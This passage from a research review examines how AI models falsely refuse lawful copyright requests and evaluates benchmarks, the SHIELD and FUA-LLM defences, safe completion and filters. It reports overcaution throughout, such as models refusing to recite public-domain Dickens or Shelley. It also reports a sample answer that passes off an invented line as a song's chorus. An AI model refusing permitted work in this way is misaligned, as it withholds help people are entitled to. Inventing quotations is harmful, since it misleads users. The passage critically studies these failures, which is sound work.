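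The instructions given to a judge model also affect what counts as a refusal. In their study of text in images, Xu and colleagues told the judge to count an irrelevant answer as an indirect refusal. This catches evasive answers, but also errors, such as a model misreading a blurred page. Because the judge could answer only "yes" or "no", the results don't distinguish between the two.

A better evaluation would separately record whether the user got what she asked for, what reason the assistant gave for any refusal, and what it supplied instead. For known texts, a program can do much of the first check by comparing the answer with the original. Someone has to read a new parody, because there is no existing text to compare it with.

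### Do general benchmarks include copyright controls?

Developers commonly check for needless refusals with general test sets such as XSTest, but none of XSTest's categories concerns copyright. Jordan found that recent models refused at most 2.8% of the prompts in XSTest but between 15.2% and 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a newer and harder set. Jordan reports these results by test set, not by subject. No general test appears to publish a separate false-refusal rate for copyright, so a model could score well overall and still refuse every request for a public-domain song.

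Some safety benchmarks cover copyright, but they test only whether a model reproduces material it should withhold. HarmBench, for example, includes prompts for song lyrics and passages from books, and counts it as a failure if the model reproduces them.

Vij and colleagues used 100 intellectual property prompts from MLCommons, an industry consortium. They say their test sets mixed benign prompts with attempts to provoke a violation. At least one prompt seems to invite a general discussion of why large companies can protect their rights more easily than small creators. But the graders mainly checked whether an answer endorsed, enabled or encouraged a violation. A refusal does none of those things, so a model could refuse a harmless question and probably still pass.

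In the same exercise, the institutes also assessed whether the models were "overly cautious", which they defined as refusing without offering reasons or alternatives. A refusal to recite Dickens would therefore not count as overly cautious if it came with an explanation and a link to a bookshop.

One of the prompts meant to test for misuse, involving T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, had a doubtful label. The Canadian team pointed out that copyright in Eliot's work had expired in Canada at the start of 2016. The poem dates from 1922, so it is also in the public domain in the United States, but it remains protected in Britain until the end of 2035. If the prompt asked only for the text, a refusal on copyright grounds would be correct in Britain and false in North America, so the label should specify a country and a date.

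### A test for parody, fan fiction and quotation

Expiry dates are little help in testing requests for parodies, fan fiction or critical quotations, because many of the works involved are still protected. A tester needs clear cases at both ends and a separate group of uncertain ones. For an American user, the test might include these:

| Kind of request | Lawful control | Uncertain case | Request to refuse |
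|---|---|---|---|
| Parody | New comic words to a protected song, keeping only its title | A version that follows the song line by line and changes a few words in each | The song's full lyrics with one name changed |
| Fan fiction | A new Sherlock Holmes story | A new story about a living novelist's detective | A chapter of the living novelist's book with the names changed |
| Quotation | An analysis of one sentence from a pasted page of a recent novel | An analysis that quotes half of a short modern poem | A whole chapter of the novel with one line of comment |

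The three song requests should name the same song and be about equally long. For fan fiction, the tester should add a version with an invented detective, to identify refusals prompted by violence rather than copyright. Some versions should state a purpose, such as a book review, to test whether that changes the answer.

Before the test, lawyers should label each request by deciding independently whether an assistant could lawfully fulfil it. They would see the request, the user's country, the date and any stated purpose, but no assistant's answer. The panel should include lawyers who usually represent rights holders and lawyers who usually represent users. If the test covers both Germany and the United States, each country needs its own panel.

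The lawyers will often disagree, and the tester shouldn't hide this with a majority vote. Suppose five lawyers label 40 requests for fan fiction. All five agree that 12 are lawful and eight are infringing, but they disagree on the other 20. An assistant refuses three of the 12 lawful requests, a false-refusal rate of 25%, and 11 of the 20 disputed ones. If a majority considers ten of the disputed requests lawful, and the assistant refused five of those, a majority vote would raise its false-refusal rate to 8 out of 22, or 36%. The clearest report would give the 25% rate and, separately, the 11 refusals among the 20 disputed requests.

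The tester should also report how much the lawyers agreed, allowing for chance. A common measure for two people is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of requests on which they agreed and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each lawyer calls 80% of the requests lawful and they agree on 80% of them. That sounds high, but by chance alone they would agree on 68%, so kappa is only 0.12 / 0.32, or about 0.38. With agreement that weak, many of the refusals in the test are open to argument.

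Someone also has to check the answers when the assistant complies. A request for a parody may be lawful, but if the assistant's parody copies two verses of the original, the answer should count as a possible infringement, not as proper help.

Adding different requests to a test improves its precision more than repeating the same ones. In one of Jordan's experiments with Opus 5, asking each of 60 questions ten times instead of once narrowed the margin of error from 12.9 to 8.6 percentage points. Asking 60 questions instead of ten, each ten times, narrowed it from 19.4 to 8.7. Mueller and colleagues repeated most prompts 30 times but used only 40 books, and their confidence intervals reflect how much a model's answers varied but not how much the results would change with other books. With 200 different lawful requests and a true false-refusal rate of 10%, the margin of error would be about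 four percentage points either way. Getting that precision separately for parody, fan fiction and quotation would take about 600 requests.

Each request should begin a new conversation, so one refusal can't influence the next answer. The tester should record the date, the exact model version and whether the answers came from the public app or the developer's API, because the app may have extra filters. Eight of the nine models in Jordan's study had no fixed version, so anyone who repeats the study will be testing whatever versions the companies are running by then.

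## What reduces false refusals without permitting infringement?

Claude 3's refusal to recite *A Tale of Two Cities* might have come from an error about the book's copyright status, from training that rewarded refusals, or from a policy against long recitations. Fixing one cause may not fix the others. For example, looking up the publication date won't help if the model would refuse even with the correct date.

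| Cause of the false refusal | Remedy | Published tests on copyright |
|---|---|---|
| The system has the work's status wrong | Look up the status before answering | Yes, mainly on protected works |
| The model declines without offering anything useful | Train it on lawful alternatives | Yes, but without lawful control prompts |
| The model confuses lawful requests with similar infringing ones | Train it on matched pairs | Apparently none |
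| Training makes refusal too attractive | Penalise needless refusals | Apparently none |
| A filter blocks text that anyone may copy | Exempt public-domain and licensed text | Apparently none |
| The answer depends on facts about the user | Ask for them | Apparently none |

### Looking up a work's status

Besides their benchmark, Liu and colleagues built a defence, also called SHIELD, that runs outside the model and needs no retraining. It has three steps:

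1. A detector compares the request with an index of known texts, using runs of ten words, and flags a work after five matches in a row. It also looks for titles and authors.
2. A verifier checks whether the work is on Project Gutenberg and, if so, treats it as public domain. Otherwise it asks Perplexity, an AI search service, and stores the answer for next time.
3. If the work is protected, a guide adds examples to the prompt. They show the model that it should refuse to recite the text but may summarise it or name its author. If the work is free, the guide adds nothing.

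The defence was effective at stopping recitation. It raised the refusal rate for protected books from 49% to 100% for GPT-4o, from 5% to 95% for Llama 3, and from 0% to 92% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. These results are from 2024, and the models have since been replaced.

SHIELD did not change any result on public-domain books and poems. Liu and colleagues conclude that it causes no further overprotection, which is true of this test. But Claude 3 still refused most prompts for these works. SHIELD does not intervene when it finds that a work is in the public domain, so a model that was already too cautious stays that way. The researchers acknowledge that they offer no solution. They think one would be hard to achieve without retraining, because the model treats refusal as a safeguard.

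The test was also easier than it looks, because the researchers built the detector's index from protected works, and requests for *Hamlet* apparently never reached the verifier. A harder test would include a modern edition of *Hamlet* in the index, so that the detector would flag the play and the verifier would have to clear it.

The model will probably repeat the verifier's mistakes. When Liu and colleagues labelled public-domain books as protected, small models refused most requests for them. Suppose a verifier wrongly marks 50 of 1,000 old books as protected, and the model refuses 96% of requests marked that way. The model would refuse about 48 of the 50, and because the verifier stores its answers, every later user would get the same refusal until someone corrected the entry.

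The detector can also identify the wrong book. In an example from Sen Sharma and colleagues, a user asks for the opening of the first Harry Potter novel and SHIELD refuses to recite *A Brief History of Time*. Both books are protected, so the mistake made no difference, but mistaking a public-domain novel for a protected one would produce a false refusal.

A more basic problem is that the verifier looks up a book's copyright status by title and author, without specifying the user's country or which translation she wants. That can't produce a correct answer for *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, which is in the public domain in Britain but protected in the United States. In effect, SHIELD applied the strictest country's law to the 20 books in the benchmark whose status varies by country, raising the refusal rate to at least 82.5% for every model and to 100% for six of the eight.

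A better verifier would account for the country, date and edition, but there is no complete database to consult. According to Liu and colleagues, the US Copyright Office's catalogue records registrations and doesn't clearly separate works from editions, and Open Library's data doesn't include copyright status. Project Gutenberg lists only some of the works that are out of copyright.

Verifiers also need to recognise licences. CopyGuard, the safeguard for text in images, runs a similar status check and suggests a lawful alternative, but in the book checks by Xu and colleagues it can classify a book only as "in copyright" or "public domain". A novel released under a Creative Commons licence is still in copyright, so CopyGuard would treat it like a novel with all rights reserved. The Wikipedia pages that GPT models refused to repeat in the study by Dai and colleagues raise the same problem,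 since their text is protected but anyone may copy it with attribution.

Speed is a smaller concern. SHIELD added about 1% or less to the time Llama 3 took to answer requests for public-domain books. For protected books, checking the request first cut the time to 43% of normal, because refusals are much shorter than book passages. Checking the finished answer instead raised the time to 157% of normal, because the model sometimes had to write a second answer. These timings don't show how long a user would wait for a fresh web search.

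A status check could help users more if it also added a note to the prompt when a work is out of copyright, such as "This text is in the public domain in the user's country, and you may quote all of it." This would be easy to test on a model that refuses to quote Dickens, but no one appears to have published such a test. The note might not be enough for a model like GPT-4, which sometimes gave the right date and refused anyway.

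### Teaching a model to offer something lawful

Sen Sharma and colleagues wanted to replace blunt refusals with useful, lawful answers. They worked with ten intellectual property lawyers to build a training set, FairUseDB, and used it to train FUA-LLM (Fair Use Aligned Language Models).

They first trained Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, on American fair use cases. Then they chose nine kinds of request that they considered risky, including requests for verbatim excerpts, translations, fan fiction and imitations of style. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini wrote the prompts, and 9,000 remained after filtering and expert review. The case-trained model and the ordinary version of Qwen both answered each prompt, and the lawyers reviewed the two answers to decide which was better.

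The researchers trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does the work of RLHF without a separate reward model. In RLHF, the chance that raters prefer one answer to another depends on the difference between two scores. DPO calculates each score from the model itself:

score of an answer = β × log(probability under the new model / probability under the starting model).

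Here β is a positive number that controls how far the new model may move from the old one. Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Training doesn't include the lawyers' reasons for preferring an answer, so if the preferred answers usually decline to quote, the model learns to decline.

The researchers evaluated the result with two measures of their own. Each starts with a helpfulness score H and an estimated risk of infringement R, both between 0 and 1. The first measure is

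Utility = αH − βR,

where the weights α and β set the relative importance of helpfulness and risk. (This β has nothing to do with the one in DPO.) The second, the compliance-aware harmonic mean (CAH), combines helpfulness with a safety score, S = 1 − R:

CAH = (1 + β²)HS / (β²S + H).

If either H or S is close to zero, so is CAH. A model therefore can't get a high score by unhelpfully refusing everything or by reciting whatever users request.

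These are the average results for Llama 3.1 8B, where "overlap" measures how closely the output matched protected text:

| Version | Overlap (lower is better) | Utility | CAH |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 7.20 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Instructions in the prompt | 5.57 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| MemFree | 3.36 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| SHIELD | 2.06 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| FUA-LLM | 3.28 | 0.37 | 0.76 |

FUA-LLM was much more useful than SHIELD by these measures, but its output had somewhat more overlap. That trade is sensible if the extra overlap consists of short, lawful quotations. But SHIELD's low utility is unsurprising, because all the test prompts came from the same nine risky categories, where it is supposed to refuse. The test had no lawful control prompts, so it can't show whether FUA-LLM would recite Dickens or write a lawful parody.

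FUA-LLM's advantage also depended on how the researchers prompted the model. In a separate test that gave Llama 3.1 the opening of a protected text to continue, FUA-LLM's utility was 0.28, below MemFree's 0.49. The main results also list a utility of 5.26 for SHIELD on Qwen, which is probably a misprint because every other figure in that column is below 1.

CAH can also reward false refusals. Suppose a critic asks for two lawful lines of a song. One answer quotes them and scores 1 for helpfulness, but the risk classifier detects protected words and sets R at 0.4. With β = 1, its CAH is 1.2 / 1.6, or 0.75. Another answer politely declines, discusses the song's themes, and scores 0.7 for helpfulness with no risk. Its CAH is 1.4 / 1.7, or about 0.82. The false refusal scores higher because the classifier penalised a lawful quotation.

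Ten copyright experts also rated FUA-LLM's answers on a scale from 1 to 10, with an average of 8.08. Summaries and reviews scored highest, at 8.6, and verbatim excerpts lowest, at 7.5. These ratings are encouraging, but they can't be compared with other methods because the published table gives ratings only for FUA-LLM. The paper also doesn't say whether these experts were the same ten lawyers who helped build the training data.

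### When the cure contains the disease

Many of the sample answers that Sen Sharma and colleagues publish are themselves false refusals, or close to it. In one, a student writing an essay asks for the first stanza of Shelley's "Ode to the West Wind", published in 1820, and is refused because the poem "enjoys strong copyright protection". Another gives *Hamlet* the same copyright status as Bob Dylan's Nobel lecture. A third is a refusal to rewrite John F. Kennedy's inaugural address without his estate's permission, although the address is almost certainly a US government work, and such works have no American copyright.

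The paper doesn't explain whether these samples are training data or the finished model's output. If they are training data, the researchers were teaching the model that Shelley's work is protected by copyright. If they are output, the training failed to prevent that mistake. The full system might still avoid it, because a web search is supposed to send only requests about protected works to FUA-LLM, but this depends entirely on the search correctly identifying Shelley's work as unprotected.

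The sample answers about protected works are cautious in ways a fair use lawyer might dispute. One declines to give 100 words of a Harry Potter novel to someone who wants to study them. Another declines to write an alternative ending in which Hermione unmasks Professor Quirrell, then suggests that the user write it as fan fiction. A third, about the film *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, treats even a detailed discussion of a different ending as risky.

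The software examples go further. According to one, reverse-engineering a program (taking it apart to learn how it works) is generally not fair use. But in *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), a US appeals court held that it can be, if copying the code is the only way to reach its unprotected ideas and there is a legitimate reason for copying it.

The suggested alternatives can be worse than a refusal alone. When a user asks for the chorus of Adele's "Someone Like You" to comfort a friend, the sample response declines and drafts a consoling message instead. The message includes a line presented as being from "the chorus of that song", but the line isn't in the song.

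One likely reason the lawyer-reviewed data contained so much caution is that all nine categories describe infringement risks, leaving no obvious place for a request that the model should simply fulfil. Another is that models wrote both answers in each pair. If both answers to the Shelley request were refusals, the lawyers could choose only the better-written one. Reviewing 9,000 pairs was also a lot of work for ten people, about 900 each if they divided the pairs evenly.

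The method could still teach a model to recite Shelley, because the researchers listed "overly restrictive" answers among those the lawyers could reject. That would require prompts about Shelley for which at least one of the two answers contained the poem.

### Showing raters the difference

The most direct way to provide such prompts is in matched pairs that differ only in a legally relevant fact. For example, an American and a British user might each ask for the first chapter of *The Murder at the Vicarage*. In 2026, the assistant should give it to the American, because the book is in the public domain in the United States, but not to the British user. The title, author and wording are identical, so a model can't answer both requests correctly based on Christie's name alone.

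Other pairs could vary the amount of text or the purpose. For example, one user could ask for four lines of "Roar" for a review that discusses each of them, and another could ask for the whole song for a poster. Raters should see the relevant dates, countries and licences beside each request, so that they don't have to guess facts such as when a poet died. The prompts should also include the current date. Otherwise the model may memorise that *The Sittaford Mystery* is protected and continue to refuse requests for its text after it enters the US public domain on 1 January 2027.

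The evidence for matched examples comes from research on dangerous requests. In experiments by Xue and colleagues, a small set of matched examples reduced false refusals more than a far larger set of ordinary ones, but the model also complied with somewhat more harmful requests. A rights holder could reasonably object that training a model to recite old songs might make it more likely to recite new ones. The developer would have to test both kinds of request after every round of training.

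A developer could also penalise needless refusals. In the example of the 100 old poems, a one-point penalty stopped the assistant from refusing everything, but it then recited the protected poems along with the free ones. The penalty makes the assistant less cautious but doesn't help it tell protected poems from free ones, so it is safest to add the penalty after improving the assistant's information about copyright status.

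Uncertain requests need training labels that record how raters split, not just the majority's view. Suppose three of five lawyers would write a requested fan story and two would refuse. If the developer records only the majority's view, the reward model learns that writing the story is simply correct. If the developer records the split, the reward model learns to score the story only about 0.4 points above the refusal, because 1 / (1 + e^−0.4) is about 0.6, the share of lawyers who would write it. When nine out of ten raters agree, the gap is 2.2 points. The smaller gap keeps a doubtful case from teaching the model a firm rule in either direction.

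The developer could also leave disputed requests out of training, which takes less work but gives the model no guidance on much of fan fiction. It could instead reward a middle course, such as writing a new scene that uses the characters but none of the original dialogue. Rights holders may object to treating a split vote as permission, and users may object to treating it as a prohibition. No published study appears to have tested any of these choices on copyright requests.

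### From refusal to safe completion

OpenAI introduced safe completion with GPT-5 in August 2025. This method trains the model to give the most helpful answer it can within the safety policy. Training is based on the safety of the answer, whereas OpenAI's earlier safety training focused on whether to accept or refuse the request. According to OpenAI, the reward is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, so an unsafe answer gets a low reward even if it is helpful.

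OpenAI reported that this made the model safer and more helpful than its refusal-trained predecessor, o3, on requests that could serve good or bad purposes. Its examples were from fields such as biology and cybersecurity, where a general explanation may be safe even when detailed instructions are not. OpenAI did not report results for copyright.

The approach suits some copyright requests well. If a user asks for all the words of "I Will Survive", the assistant could quote a line, explain how the verses develop and link to a licensed copy. If the user mentions needing new lyrics for a retirement party, it could write those too. Judging the answer makes particular sense for creative work, because a new story about Arya Stark may be lawful when a copied chapter is not, even if the two requests start with the same few words.

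But safe completion still depends on judging accurately what is safe. Suppose a user asks for a chapter of Dickens and the grader wrongly believes it is protected by copyright. Reciting the chapter scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, which multiply to 0. A summary scores perhaps 0.4 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, which multiply to 0.4. The model learns to offer the summary, as Claude 3 did in 2024. For a public-domain book, this can replace an obvious false refusal with one that is harder to notice.

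*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which evaluated two models in several languages, describes a similar answer to a French prompt. The prompt asked for strategies to exploit gaps in intellectual property law and use protected material without being penalised. The model declined and recommended public-domain and Creative Commons works, which the evaluators noted did not answer the question. The prompt was suspiciously worded, so declining part of it was reasonable. But the model could have explained the quotation and parody exceptions, since recommending other works doesn't help someone who needs to quote a particular modern novel.

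### Filters that let old text through

Retraining the model won't help if an output filter still blocks quotations from Dickens. A developer could fix this by having the filter check the copyright status of each match before it stops the answer. The filter should check the matched words rather than just the title, because a title can cover several translations and editions whose copyright status may differ.

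A filter can avoid some false refusals by comparing the words it matches with a collection of dated old texts. If a publisher submits a new edition of *A Tale of Two Cities*, the filter will at first flag both Dickens's chapters and the modern introduction. It can then release the chapters because they appear in a copy from 1859, and continue to block the introduction because it does not. The same check would clear a Shakespeare sonnet in a modern novel but still block James Strachey's 1961 translation of Freud, whose words appear in no older book.

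This filter would take work to build and maintain. Scanned books contain errors, and a European version would need authors' dates of death as well as publication dates. The filter would also need a list of openly licensed text and any license conditions, such as attribution.

Rights holders' main objection would be that one wrong entry could release a protected book to everyone. They could reasonably ask for a quick way to report errors. A developer could begin with works that are out of copyright almost everywhere, such as Dickens's novels, and leave doubtful cases for later. Under its court-ordered agreement with the music publishers, Anthropic may change its guardrails on lyrics as long as it doesn't materially weaken them. Allowing Claude to print "Greensleeves" shouldn't violate that agreement, since none of the publishers can own the old words.

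### Asking, quoting, linking and licensing

An assistant can sometimes avoid a false refusal by asking which country the user is in. This would help if a user wants the opening of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, which is still under copyright in some countries but not others. Liu and colleagues suggest using the user's location automatically, which avoids the question but can give the wrong result for travellers, and some people don't want an assistant to use their location. Publishers would point out that users can also lie about where they are or disguise it. The assistant should ask only when the answer matters, which it doesn't for Dickens because his novels are out of copyright.

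Asking about purpose is less reliable. Anyone who wants a song's full lyrics can claim to be a critic, and the assistant can't check. But the assistant can still use a stated purpose to shape its answer. If a user says she is writing a review, it can quote two lines and discuss them, which would be lawful for a real critic and would give someone pretending to be one very little of the song. OpenAI's rule against asking about intent, which it wrote for illicit requests, may discourage its models from asking about purpose here. Asking also adds a step for honest users and may make them feel they are under suspicion.

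A developer could also let the assistant quote a few lines of a song or a paragraph of a novel by default, without asking why the user wants them, when the answer discusses the quotation. This would help most critics, but it has two weaknesses. Models misremember text, so the assistant should copy from a reliable source where it can. Users could also collect a 40-line song in ten requests for four lines each, which music publishers would be right to worry about. The developer could limit the total quoted from each work within a conversation, but a determined user could start a new one, and tracking people across conversations would intrude heavily on their privacy just to protect one song.

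Linking to a lawful copy harms rights holders the least and may bring them readers. For a protected work, the assistant can point to a licensed lyrics site, a bookshop or a library, as one of the FUA-LLM samples does for August Wilson's play *Fences*. For a public-domain work, a link to Project Gutenberg is useful but doesn't fully replace the text. A blind user may find it easier to have the assistant read a chapter aloud, and a teacher may want the text in the same conversation as her questions about it. The assistant could recite from the linked copy, which would also prevent memory errors.

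A licence lets a developer provide the protected text. Publishers already license lyrics to AI companies, so an assistant could in principle print all of "Roar" under such a licence. Licensing is the only remedy here that would make many currently infringing requests lawful. However, large developers can afford it more easily than small ones, and it covers only the owners who agree, while some authors don't want a machine to reproduce their work whatever the fee.

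Licensing could narrow lawful use if developers handled it badly. An owner might sell the right to print a song on condition that the assistant never parodies it. A developer that accepted would give up a use that is lawful without a licence. Licensing also carries a legal risk. American courts consider lost licensing income when they weigh fair use, so regular payments for short quotations could help an owner argue that such quotations have a market. A developer could reduce both problems by paying for full texts and keeping quotation and parody out of the contract.
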